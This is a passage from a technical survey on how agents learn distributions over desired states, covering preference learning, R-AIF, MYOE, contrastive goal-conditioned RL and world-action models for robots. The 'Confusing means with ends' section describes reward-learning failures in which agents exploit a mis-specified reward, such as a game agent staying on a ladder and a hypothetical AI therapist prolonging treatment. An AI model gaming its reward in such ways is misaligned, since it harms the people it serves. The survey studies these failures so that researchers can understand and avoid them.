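of being an example, where $q$ is the distribution of visited states. The odds, $D/(1-D)$, equal $p^*(s)/q(s)$. Such a classifier measures how much more common a state is among the examples than in the agent's present behaviour, and it needs retraining as the behaviour changes.

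Two methods from 2021 used success examples differently. Example-based control, from Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, estimates how likely an action is to lead eventually to a state like the examples. That estimate is a value function, even though nobody supplied a reward. DisCo RL (distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning) fits a distribution to the examples and gives its parameters to the policy as an input. If mugs change position between examples but a coffee grinder doesn't, the fitted distribution is wide for the mugs and narrow for the grinder, so moving the grinder lowers a state's probability more than moving a mug does.

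The same calculation applies to features that the photographs share by accident. If the owner took every photograph in daylight, the learned distribution is narrow for brightness too, so the model assigns a low probability to a tidy kitchen at night.

In text, the equivalent of the finished state is an answer that an annotator approved. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) treats preferred answers as samples from a distribution $p^+(y\mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and rejected answers as samples from a second distribution. It then trains a language model to match $p^+$. The paper calls $p^+$ "true human preference", with the caveat that this is the preference of whoever labelled the data, not one that all people share.

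### Comparisons between two options

Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons. An annotator reads two answers and picks one, and the developers train a reward model $r$ so that the difference between its scores predicts the choice:

$$\Pr(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

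*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) points out that psychologists have a model of choice with the same form. Under the Luce choice rule, a person has an implicit distribution $p^*$ over outcomes and picks $A$ over $B$ with probability $p^*(A)/(p^*(A)+p^*(B))$. If annotators choose this way, the training loss is lowest when $e^{r(x)}$ is proportional to $p^*(x)$. The reward model's score $r(x)$ is then $\log p^*(x)$ plus a constant. This is the conversion from the previous section, now learned from data. In a simulation with 32,768 random pairs, a small network trained as a reward model reproduced a two-peaked distribution that it had never seen directly.

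Suppose the kitchen's owner compares pictures and chooses the drying rack over the dishwasher 78% of the time, and the dishwasher over the windowsill 67% of the time. These choices imply ratios of 3.5 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the probabilities are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but they now come from the owner's choices rather than from where the mugs stood. An owner who uses the rack only because the dishwasher is usually full could still pick the dishwasher in every comparison.

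Choices still don't measure strength of preference very well. If an owner likes the rack slightly better but picks it every time, the ratio goes towards infinity and the dishwasher's probability goes towards zero.

The implied distribution also depends on an assumption about how people choose. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from an ideal language model $\pi^*$ and assumes that, for a prompt $x$, the odds of an annotator preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ are

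$$\left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The developers choose $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$, the owner's choices give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\gamma=0.5$, the same choices give 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, the squared and rescaled probabilities from the previous section. This difference affects only an agent that matches the distribution.

*Beyond RLHF* also identifies a weakness in the usual objective, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty should shrink as comparisons accumulate, but without it the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer, and with it the policy never quite reaches $\pi^*$. Adding an entropy term solves this by replacing the expected log-probability objective with distribution matching, which minimises the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$.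 *Beyond RLHF* proves that the remaining error then falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons, assuming that $\pi^*$ is among the candidate models and that the compared answers cover the relevant possibilities.

For a chatbot, the desired state is an answer, so a language model that has learned the distribution of desired answers can produce one by sampling. A robot that has learned a distribution over desired kitchen states must also act to bring the kitchen into one of them, for example by moving the mugs.

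#### When annotators disagree

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot, with no record of who made which choice. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys. This can happen under the Luce rule because choices depend only on the ratio between the options' probabilities. For the iced-coffee drinker, lukewarm and hot coffee both have tiny probabilities, but lukewarm's is much larger, so that person chooses lukewarm over hot almost every time. Likewise, the hot-coffee drinker almost always chooses lukewarm over iced.

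If each person had instead supplied examples of coffees they liked, the pooled data would have had two peaks, one iced and one hot. Comparisons lose this information because they don't record whether either option was good. One remedy is to include the person's identity in the context. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who was who, but the same approach failed in a larger experiment with language models.

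Text poses another problem. Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so long sentences are improbable. In one experiment, researchers replaced the human annotator with a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Under the Luce rule, the model would choose a sentence of 20 tokens or fewer over one of 30 or more about 97% of the time, even though it almost never produced such short sentences itself. Adjusting the probabilities for length reduced this to 5%. Human annotators tend, if anything, to prefer slightly longer answers, so a sentence's raw probability is a poor guide to how much people like it.

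### R-AIF and the states along a successful demonstration

A demonstration contains hundreds of states, while a photograph of the result contains only one. *R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used demonstrations to learn a prior preference for simulated robots that see through cameras and are rewarded only for reaching the goal. Earlier active inference agents used a goal image or a hand-written preference. A goal image gives a robot little guidance while it is still far from the goal, and writing a preference over images by hand is impractical.

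R-AIF (robust active inference) has two recurrent networks, a world model and a preference model. The world model encodes a camera image $o_t$ as a latent state $s_t$, a compact numerical description, and predicts the next latent state from the previous one and the action, $p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. The preference model has its own encoder, $q_\phi(s_t\mid o_t)$, and a transition prior that doesn't take the action as input, $p_\phi(s_t\mid s_{t-1})$. It can therefore predict only what usually comes next in the episodes it trained on, whereas the world model can predict the effect of a particular action, such as moving the arm left. If those episodes ended well, running the preference model forward from the current view gives a sequence of preferred states, each of which the world model's decoder can turn into a picture.

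Training uses both successes and failures. After each episode, the program gives every step a preference rate $\rho_t$. In a successful episode, the rate is positive, highest where the robot has reached the goal, and smaller for earlier steps. In a failed one it is negative, and it shrinks going backwards from the end. The preference model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\mathbb{1}[\rho_t>0]\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(s_t\mid o_t)\,\|\,p_\phi(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\big)-\rho_t\,\mathrm{sim}(\hat s_t,s_t).$$

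The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\rho_t>0]$ is a mask that equals one for desired states and zero for the rest, so the transition prior learns to predict only steps from successful episodes. The last term is a contrastive loss that compares the preference model's encoding $\hat s_t$ with the world model's encoding $s_t$ of the same image. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two encodings point in the same direction. Training increases this similarity when $\rho_t$ is positive and decreases it when $\rho_t$ is negative.

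The demonstrations came from other reinforcement-learning agents that had trained on easier versions of the tasks. R-AIF received about 22 episodes for mountain car, in which an underpowered car must get up a hill; 6 for each of 13 Meta-World manipulation tasks; and 40 for each of two tasks in the robosuite simulator. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with DreamerV3, a strong agent that trains a policy and a critic inside a learned world model. Each agent had four trials per task. R-AIF had a higher success rate on nine of the 16 tasks. On the other seven, the two agents' rates were the same to one decimal place, and on one of these, disassembly, both scored zero.

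| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Door opening (robosuite) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Push | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Block lifting (robosuite) | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Handle pull | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Lever pull | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Plate slide | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Soccer | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pick and place | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mountain car | 1.0 | 0.9 |

On four of the tasks that both agents mastered, DreamerV3 earned a slightly higher total reward, which means it reached the goal a little sooner. Nguyen and colleagues don't state in the main text whether DreamerV3 also had the demonstrations. They report that on mountain car it improved only after random exploration had produced enough successes, which suggests that it started without demonstrations. If so, some of R-AIF's advantage may come from the demonstrations themselves rather than from the preference model.

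R-AIF also has a critic. During training, the agent imagines rollouts in its world model and gives each imagined step the score

$$r_\tau+\mathrm{sim}(s_\tau,\hat s_\tau)-\mathrm{IG}_\tau,$$

where $r_\tau$ is the predicted task reward, $\hat s_\tau$ is now the preferred state for that step, and $\mathrm{IG}_\tau$ estimates how much the agent would learn about its own model. (Expected free energy, as given earlier, rewards information gain; R-AIF subtracts it, and encourages exploration through separate entropy terms.) A value network learns to predict the discounted sum of these scores, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to high values. Once trained, the policy picks an action from the current state without imagining anything. The preferred states have a direct influence on the score, since resembling them earns reward, but that influence reaches the policy through a value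 function.

### A preferred state at every step

Some of the same researchers published a successor in April 2026, *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026). The perception model in their framework, MYOE ("master your own expertise"), has two branches that share a recurrent memory $h$. The representation branch is a world model that predicts the next state $s^o$ from the last state and action. The preference branch predicts the next preferred state $s^p$ from the last preferred state and a goal vector $g$, again without the action. The goal vector can combine an instruction in words, a goal image and numbers that the network learns.

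A mask $m_t$ equals one if step $t$ belongs to a successful trajectory, from either a demonstration or the robot's own practice, and zero otherwise. It multiplies the preference branch's two main losses, one that trains the branch to predict its next state and one that keeps its states close to those the representation branch computes for the same images. Failed episodes contribute nothing to either loss, whereas R-AIF used them to push states away. The mask also gives every step of a successful trajectory the same weight.

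Because several routes can lead to the same goal, the preference branch predicts $M$ distributions instead of one. It draws a state from each and combines them as

$$\bar s^p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i(g)\,s^{p,i}_t,$$

with weights $w_i$ that depend on the goal and sum to one. An additional objective rewards the combined prediction for staying spread out. The researchers describe this as a mixture, but a true mixture would pick one of the $M$ states at random, while this formula averages them. If one weight is close to one, the difference is small. If two weights are equal and the two routes pass on either side of an obstacle, the average runs straight into it.

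#### What preference regret adds

The agent trains on imagined rollouts in which each step earns

$$R=r^o-(r^p-r^o)+\alpha H.$$

Here $r^o$ is the model's predicted reward for the imagined state, and $r^p$ is its predicted reward for the preferred state at the same step. The difference in brackets is the preference regret. $H$ is the entropy of the predicted next state, and its weight $\alpha$ is about 0.0003. If the predicted reward is 0.9 for the preferred state and 0.2 for the imagined one, the step scores −0.5 before the entropy term. If the prediction for the imagined state rises to 0.6 and the other stays at 0.9, the step scores 0.3.

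Nguyen and colleagues argue that the regret term penalises the agent for falling short of a good preferred trajectory and rewards it for beating a poor one. Rearranging the formula gives $R=2r^o-r^p+\alpha H$, so the preferred state affects the reward only through its own predicted reward, $r^p$. Two imagined states with the same predicted reward and entropy therefore score the same, however closely each resembles the preferred state. Since the preference branch doesn't receive the action, $r^p$ can differ between two imagined plans only if the shared memory retains some information about the agent's actions. Otherwise, subtracting $r^p$ changes every plan's score equally and doesn't affect the agent's choice.

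The preferred states also affect behaviour through the policy, which takes $s^p$ as an input alongside the current state. Another term in the policy's training rewards it for copying the expert's actions. Like R-AIF, MYOE also trains a value network, or critic, on the imagined rollouts, and both agents use the task reward. The two systems therefore show that a learned model of desired states can be part of a successful critic-based agent, but not that an agent can use such a model to pursue desired states without a critic.

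#### Results in simulation and on two robots

Nguyen and colleagues tested MYOE on 32 simulated tasks: 26 from Meta-World, four in a simulated kitchen and two from robosuite. This time every agent, including the competing ones, had five demonstrations per task, along with one million steps of practice and four trials. They made the tasks harder for imitators by adding noise to the robot's actions or changing the goal in every episode.

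None of the six competitors beat MYOE on any task. MYOE's success rate averaged 0.88 over the 32 tasks, compared with 0.52 for DreamerV3 with an added term for copying the expert. MYOE scored at least 0.94 on 24 tasks. It was weak at inserting a peg from the side (0.08), soccer (0.30), reaching (0.36) and sweeping an object into a hole (0.47). The researchers attribute its difficulty with tasks like soccer to objects that occupy very few pixels. It averaged 0.75 on both opening the microwave and sliding a plate back sideways, with a spread of 0.43, which is consistent with three trials succeeding and one failing completely.

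Short training may explain some of the margin. DreamerV3 mastered Meta-World's reaching task with three million steps in the R-AIF experiments, but the version that also copied the expert scored 0.02 in the MYOE experiments. Those experiments also didn't test MYOE without its preference branch, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the preferred states.

On real robots, each agent practised for 125 episodes after five short demonstrations. A six-jointed arm reached a target position in 34% of its final episodes with MYOE, 29% with PPO and 17% with DreamerV3. PPO is a widely used model-free algorithm, and both it and DreamerV3 were combined with copying. The gap between MYOE and PPO is well within the variation between trials, which was 11 points for each. A smaller arm picked up a block 89% of the time with MYOE and 81% with DreamerV3, each with a spread of 5 points.

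### Confusing means with ends

A person sorting a cupboard first puts everything on the counter. A model trained on photographs of finished kitchens gives that state a low probability, because it never appears in them. A model trained on all the steps in videos of people sorting cupboards gives it a high probability, because it appears every time. The first model therefore resembles a reward, and the second is closer to a value function. Both R-AIF and MYOE learn from states throughout the task, although R-AIF gives more weight to those near the goal.

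A network that predicts the step after the current one is useful for guiding the next movement. Its target keeps moving forward, so a robot that follows it while sorting a cupboard ends up with a sorted cupboard. But if the agent is rewarded for being in a state, it may have a reason to stay there.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a minimal example with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an attempt to leave it succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. A successful attempt leads to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal has a large reward $M$, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

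With $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1, a twentieth of the value of the real goal. Moving on then appears to earn only 1.03 per step, because the agent still spends nearly all its time in the common state, while staying in the instrumental state appears to earn 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst that any policy can achieve. Any reward above 0.99 for the instrumental state is enough to make the agent stay there.

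Marklund and colleagues define the error as a learned reward $\hat r$ that, up to scale and a constant, is a blend of the true reward and the optimal value function,

$$(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,\qquad 0<\beta\le 1.$$

They prove that in the three-state example, any fixed degree of blending, however slight, leads to the worst outcome once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. They expect similar failures wherever an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can easily stay in valuable low-reward states, though they have not proved this in general.

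Rewarding progress rather than position can prevent the problem. In a 1998 experiment, an agent earned reward for steering a bicycle closer to a goal but received no penalty for steering away, so it rode in circles. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to reward progress without changing which policies are best, by subtracting reward for every step back. The reward that Wu and colleagues derived from their network for arranging rooms is similar, since moving an object away from a likely position and back earns roughly nothing overall. R-AIF, by contrast, rewards resemblance at every step. Its moving target and the task reward both discourage lingering, but the formula does not rule it out.

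#### Comparisons contain beliefs about what happens next

When people compare short clips of behaviour, they judge each clip partly by where it seems to be heading, which makes the same confusion likely. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Among clips that end before the robot reaches the treasure, people choose the one in which it gets closer. If they judged clips only by the reward in them, they would have no preference among these clips.

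Standard reward learning ignores the fact that people may consider the future when they compare clips of behaviour. Marklund and colleagues analysed how such people compare two single steps from the same starting state. The starting state's reward is the same for both options and cancels out, so only the values of the two resulting states affect the choice. With unlimited data, the learned "reward" equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value. If the learned "reward" is read as an unnormalised log-density over states, the distribution learned from single-step comparisons is proportional to $e^{V(s)}$, not $e^{r(s)}$, so a state's probability reflects how promising it is rather than its reward alone.

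Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw a failure of this sort in 2018, when they trained agents on learned rewards to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and the reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward from therapists' choices between transcripts. Asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a good first step, so it earns reward. A cured patient stops coming, so the system might keep asking for one minute indefinitely.

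People's choices can also rest on wrong beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives another grid example, in which the robot can take a short path to the left edge or a longer one towards the treasure. Two people who both want the treasure can choose differently. One thinks that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, and chooses the short path. The other thinks the left edge is a dead end and chooses the longer one. An earlier method scores each action by how much worse it is than the best available one, and assumes that people know which is best. If the grid doesn't wrap around, that method infers from the first person's choice that there is something rewarding at the left edge.

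Marklund and Van Roy propose to score a clip by the rewards in it plus the person's estimate of what follows,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T),$$

and to learn both functions from the choices. The mistaken belief about the grid then ends up in $V$, and $r$ still describes a wish for treasure. They prove that any $r$ recovered this way ranks complete futures as the person does, provided that some reward function can express the person's preferences and that the person judges clips by one consistent picture of how the future unfolds. In simulations, the method recovered the reward even when the beliefs behind the choices were wrong.

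A designer could use the recovered $r$ to build a distribution over ends, proportional to $e^{r(s)}$, and leave $V$ out of the finished agent. But training would still need a value function to absorb the beliefs, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly. Van Roy also warns that people may judge states by things the agent's state doesn't include. For example, the owner may know which of two identical-looking mugs is clean, but the camera image can't show it.

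## How can an agent act on a desired state without unrolling possible futures?

A picture of a mug on the drying rack can specify a robot's goal, but it contains no motor commands. Planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC choose actions by simulating different sequences in a world model and keeping the one that ends nearest the target. Four other methods choose actions without comparing simulated futures. The robot can infer the action that connects two nearby states, train a policy on states it has reached before, learn how likely each action is to lead to each later state, or generate the whole desired future and derive the actions from it. A robot that uses one of these methods may still have a value function or a model of the future.

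### Inverse dynamics for nearby targets

An inverse dynamics model takes two states, one shortly after the other, and outputs the action that leads from the first to the second. Training it requires only a log of the robot moving. Each short stretch of the log gives one example, with the view before, the view after and the command in between. The robot doesn't have to succeed at any task, because a clumsy movement shows the effect of a command as well as a skilful one.

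To act, the robot gives the model the target in place of the "after" view. If the gripper is just left of the mug's handle now and closed around it in the target, the model outputs commands to move slightly right and close the fingers.

This works only over short intervals. Usually one command fits two views a fraction of a second apart, but thousands of action sequences fit views a minute apart, and many of them begin differently. The short-range problem is easy to learn. When Ai and colleagues trained π0.7, the robot model that follows generated subgoal images, it learned much faster when it received a subgoal image, because predicting the action became an inverse dynamics problem. They therefore included subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples.

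### Goal-conditioned policies and relabelled goals

For more distant targets, a robot can use a goal-conditioned policy, but training one requires examples of reaching many different goals. Hindsight relabelling produces these examples from ordinary experience. Suppose the robot tries to put a mug on the rack but leaves it beside the sink. Its actions still demonstrate how to get a mug to that spot. The training program therefore replaces the original goal with the state the robot reached, and trains the policy to output the recorded actions when given that state as its goal.

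π0.7 learned to follow subgoal images in this way. For three quarters of the real subgoal images in its training data, the program picked a frame from up to four seconds later in the same recording. For the rest, it picked the last frame of the current subtask. Since the images come from an imperfect generator when the robot is working, Ai and colleagues also trained the policy on many generated images.

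Imitating relabelled episodes copies lucky actions along with good ones. An alternative is to use the relabelled goals to train a Q-function, a value function that takes an action as well as a state. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, found that this method is sensitive to how the program picks the new goals. The program mixes next states with random states from the log, and with the wrong mix the Q-function predicted the future worse than a uniform guess. They also argued that it was unclear what these Q-functions measured. The values behaved somewhat like probabilities of future states, but added up to less than one.

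### Learning where each action tends to lead

Their solution was to estimate those probabilities directly. Imagine stopping the robot at a random future moment, with a chance of $1-\gamma$ of stopping after each step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the average wait is 100 steps. If the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, the probability of finding it in state $g$ when it stops is

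$$p^\pi_\gamma(g\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\Pr(s_{t+k+1}=g\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

In a world with few states, the agent can keep these probabilities in a table. Peter Dayan introduced such a table in 1993 and called it the successor representation. The agent can learn the table from single steps, because the entry for $g$ equals $1-\gamma$ times the chance that the next state is $g$, plus $\gamma$ times the expected entry for $g$ one step later.

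A table is useless for camera images, since the robot never sees exactly the same image twice. C-learning uses a classifier instead. The program takes a state and action from the log and pairs them either with a state that really followed, after a random delay of the kind just described, or with a state drawn at random from the whole log. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart. If it sees equal numbers of both, its ideal odds are

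$$\frac{C}{1-C}=\frac{p^\pi_\gamma(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is in the log. Suppose a mug is on the rack in 2% of all logged states. If it is there at the random later moment in 10% of cases after the robot grips the mug, and in 1% of cases after the robot opens a drawer, the odds are 5 and 0.5, so the robot should grip the mug. The robot doesn't need to know $p(g)$ to make this choice, because $p(g)$ is the same for both actions.

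*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simplified the method. One network encodes the state and action as a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and another encodes a possible future state as $\psi(g)$. Training raises the inner product $f=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)$ for pairs in which $g$ came later in the same trajectory and lowers it for random pairs. With optimal training, $f$ equals the logarithm of the odds above. To reach $g$, the robot takes the action with the highest $f$. In practice, a policy network learns to output that action, so the robot doesn't have to search for it.

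However, the log contains attempts at many different goals, so the score reflects how likely $g$ is under the robot's average behaviour. A robot that is trying to reach $g$ would get there more often. Acting greedily on the score improves on the average behaviour, and the program then collects new data and trains again. Eysenbach and colleagues proved convergence only for a version of this process that discards some of the training examples.

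In simulated walking tasks, C-learning predicted the robot's expected future state accurately even when $\gamma$ was high. A one-step world model trained on the same data was accurate over short periods but not over long ones, probably because its errors accumulated with each unrolled step. C-learning also matched earlier goal-reaching methods on simple control tasks and clearly beat them on simulated arm tasks, where it learned to release an object and grip it again. The 2022 method also outperformed its predecessors when using camera images. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) applied it to robots that learn from recorded data, with images as both states and goals, and *PRTS* (2026) uses the same idea in a robot system.

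### Why the density is a Q-function

Suppose an agent earns one point every time a step leaves it in state $g$. Its Q-function is the expected discounted total,

$$Q^\pi_g(s,a)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\Pr(s_{t+k+1}=g\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a)=\frac{p^\pi_\gamma(g\mid s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the same sum as before without the factor $1-\gamma$, so an agent that has learned the density of future states has also learned a value function for every possible goal, even if no one specified a reward.

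With continuous states, the agent has zero chance of hitting $g$ exactly, so it would never earn the point and the Q-function would be zero everywhere. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this by making the reward proportional to the probability density of arriving at $g$ on the next step. They prove that $e^f$ equals the Q-function divided by $p(g)$ when $f$ is the ideal score.

The formula's score also depends on how soon the robot reaches $g$ and how long it stays, so "the probability of reaching $g$" is a loose description. With $\gamma=0.9$, an action that gets the robot to $g$ on the third step and keeps it there scores 0.81. If the robot leaves after one step, the score is 0.081. If the robot always stays once it arrives, an action that is certain to reach $g$ on the sixth step scores 0.59, less than the 0.70 for an action with a 70% chance of arriving at once and a 30% chance of never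 arriving.

### What it is worth to separate reachability from desire

In LeCun's architecture, the critic combines how bad a future would be with how likely it is. In C-learning and contrastive reinforcement learning, the critic measures only how readily a state comes about, and a separate model $p^*$ can represent the desired states. The critic can then learn from any log of behaviour, including one recorded before anyone chose a goal. If the owner starts wanting mugs in the dishwasher instead of on the rack, only $p^*$ has to change, whereas a value function would need retraining.

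Separating $p^*$ from the critic also makes it easier to tell means from ends. If $p^*$ is learned from photographs of finished kitchens, only the critic records that emptying a cupboard onto the counter is useful, so this step can't be mistaken for something the owner wants.

However, the separation lasts only as long as the agent picks a target first and then pursues it. Suppose it instead weighs all the states it might reach by how desirable they are, using the expected log-probability objective. It then computes

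$$\sum_g p^\pi_\gamma(g\mid s,a)\,\ln p^*(g\mid c)=(1-\gamma)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is now the ordinary Q-function for a reward of $\ln p^*$ on each arrival. The designer can still replace $p^*$ without retraining the critic, but the agent chooses as any value-maximising agent would. Replacing $p^*$ has a limit too, because the density describes where a particular policy leads. If a new goal calls for very different behaviour, the old predictions may be badly wrong.

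### The "Hope function"

An exchange on an alignment forum discussed many of the same ideas informally. The proposer first described how value functions combine experience. If one episode runs A → B → C and ends in a reward, and another runs D → A → E → F and ends in punishment, the agent learns that D is a promising state, because it leads to A, from which the agent could have gone to B. But if the agent later finds a shortcut from A to C, or a route from F to a huge reward, it has to update its value estimates backwards, one step at a time.

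The proposal was to learn a distribution over future states, weighted by reward, in place of a single number:

$$\mathrm{Hope}(s,a)=r\,s'+\gamma\,\mathrm{Hope}(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, written as a vector, $r$ is the reward for getting there and $a'$ is the best action from there. The agent would pass this distribution as a target to a decision transformer, a policy network that takes a desired outcome as input. The proposer expected the agent to learn faster, because a distribution carries more information than a number. The proposer also expected oversight to be easier, because people could see which states the agent meant to get its reward from. The proposer had not tested the idea.

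Two commenters noted that the Hope function is close to the successor representation. The proposer replied that weighting by reward matters because it turns a prediction of what might happen into a goal. When the reward depends only on the state reached, the entry for state $g$ is $r(g)\,p^\pi_\gamma(g\mid s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, and the entries add up to the ordinary Q-function. Each entry thus combines how much a state is wanted with how reachable it is. The entries show where the expected reward comes from, but they go out of date if the owner's wishes change, whereas a successor representation needs only new reward weights.

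One of the commenters also thought that an explicit world model solves the original problem better. An agent that discovers the shortcut can update its model, plan again and take the shortcut in the same episode, without needing more experience to update the values of earlier states. The proposer objected that planning agents also rely on value functions. DreamerV3, for instance, unrolls its model for only 16 steps and uses a value function for everything after that. The commenter answered that simulating 16 steps still takes far fewer resources than taking 16 real ones. The commenter also expected large models trained to follow detailed prompts to learn representations like the successor representation without anyone designing them. The two never settled the matter. Both points hold, because an agent with an explicit model can quickly account for a discovery within the length of its rollout,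 but beyond that it still has to pass value estimates backwards.

### Generating the desired future

Two systems from 2023 established the fourth method. UniPi, by Yilun Du and colleagues, took the current camera view and an instruction and generated a short video of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model then inferred the action that would lead from each frame to the next. SuSIE, described earlier, gave its policy a single subgoal image instead. A video keeps each target close to the one before, which suits inverse dynamics, but a single image takes less computation and lets the policy find its own route.

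Later systems follow both patterns. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes Vidar, which joins a video generator to an inverse dynamics model, and CoT-VLA, which predicts an image of the goal before it produces actions. LaWAM, according to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), predicts an encoded subgoal instead of an image. Researchers now call systems that predict the future together with the action "world-action models", though some need to make the prediction only during training. *Physical AI* (2026) describes GR-1, which learns to predict future images and actions but needs to output only the actions when it runs. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, also describes systems that pass a video model's internal features to a policy without producing the finished video.

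Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built one of the strongest systems, DreamZero, by retraining a video generator with 14 billion parameters. One network generates the video $o_{1:H}$ and the actions $a_{1:H}$ together, given the views so far, $o_{\le 0}$, and an instruction $c$. Leaving out the robot's joint positions, which it also receives, the probability splits into two familiar parts:

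$$p(o_{1:H},a_{1:H}\mid o_{\le 0},c)=\underbrace{p(o_{1:H}\mid o_{\le 0},c)}_{\text{desired future}}\;\underbrace{p(a_{1:H}\mid o_{\le 0},o_{1:H})}_{\text{inverse dynamics}}.$$

Each block covers 1.6 seconds. After the robot has moved, real camera frames replace the generated ones in the network's memory, so errors don't accumulate from one video to the next.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot and tested it in new places with new objects. They compared it with vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction straight to movements, and gave credit for partly finished tasks. On ten kinds of task from the training data, DreamZero averaged 62.2% and the best competitor 27.4%, although the competitor had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. On ten tasks that were absent from the training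 data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 39.5% and 16.3%. On a second robot, DreamZero completed 49% of the work on 20 unfamiliar tasks but fully succeeded in only 22.5% of trials, while its two competitors fully succeeded in 12.5% and 7.5%.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in its generated video, which the robot usually followed even when it showed the wrong thing. A 5-billion-parameter version produced more faulty video and completed 21% of the work on simple pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for a larger version with the same training. DreamZero can also learn from videos of demonstrations without recorded actions. Training on twelve minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks raised its score on them from 38.3% to 54.3%, with standard errors of about 8 and 10 points.

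π0.7 shows what single subgoal images can add. Its makers had recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but none of the reverse, and without subgoal images the robot tended to fail when they asked for the reverse. With the images, it succeeded much more often, because the image generator had learned from the web what the instruction meant. On short new tasks such as wiping headphones, the images made little difference. In another test, π0.7 folded shirts on a large two-armed robot that had no laundry in its training data. It succeeded in 80% of trials, while ten experienced human operators, controlling that robot for this task for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. The 80% probably includes the help of subgoal images, since Ai and colleagues give shirt folding on this robot as an example of using them.

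### Does the robot need to see the finished picture?

Generating video is slow, so some designers train robots to predict it but skip the prediction when the robot runs. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, tested how skipping it affects performance. They trained two versions of a system with the same video model, data and training budget, but only one could use the predicted future when choosing actions. On familiar simulated tasks, that version succeeded 97.75% of the time and the other 96.85%, but they differed widely when something changed.

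Zhou and colleagues then stopped the future-generating version partway through generation. Its video model normally starts from random noise and cleans it up over ten steps. Running the model once, on pure noise, gave almost the full benefit, and the other nine steps added at most 1.8 percentage points. They then built a third version, Simple-WAM, which is trained to use a single pass over noise.

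| Simulated test (success rate, %) | Generates the future | Skips the future | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cameras, lighting, layout and so on | 67.7 | 53.8 | 79.5 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0 | 88.5 | 97.2 |
| New tasks | 6.3 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| New tasks, after training on video of them without actions | 69.9 | 5.9 | 73.6 |
| Time per block of actions (milliseconds) | 287 | 62 | 75 |

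On a real robot, training on video of a new sorting task raised Simple-WAM's success rate on that task from 2.2% to 87.8%. The video was evidently enough, provided that the part of the network that chooses actions could use what the video part had learned.

DreamZero seems to contradict this, because cutting its clean-up steps from four to one lowered its score on a table-clearing task from 83% to 52%. The difference probably comes from training. DreamZero's training always added the same amount of noise to the video and the actions, so the network never learned to produce clean actions from a noisy video. In the system that Zhou and colleagues tested, the two amounts varied independently during training. When Ye and colleagues added training with noisier video, the score with a single step rose to 74%.

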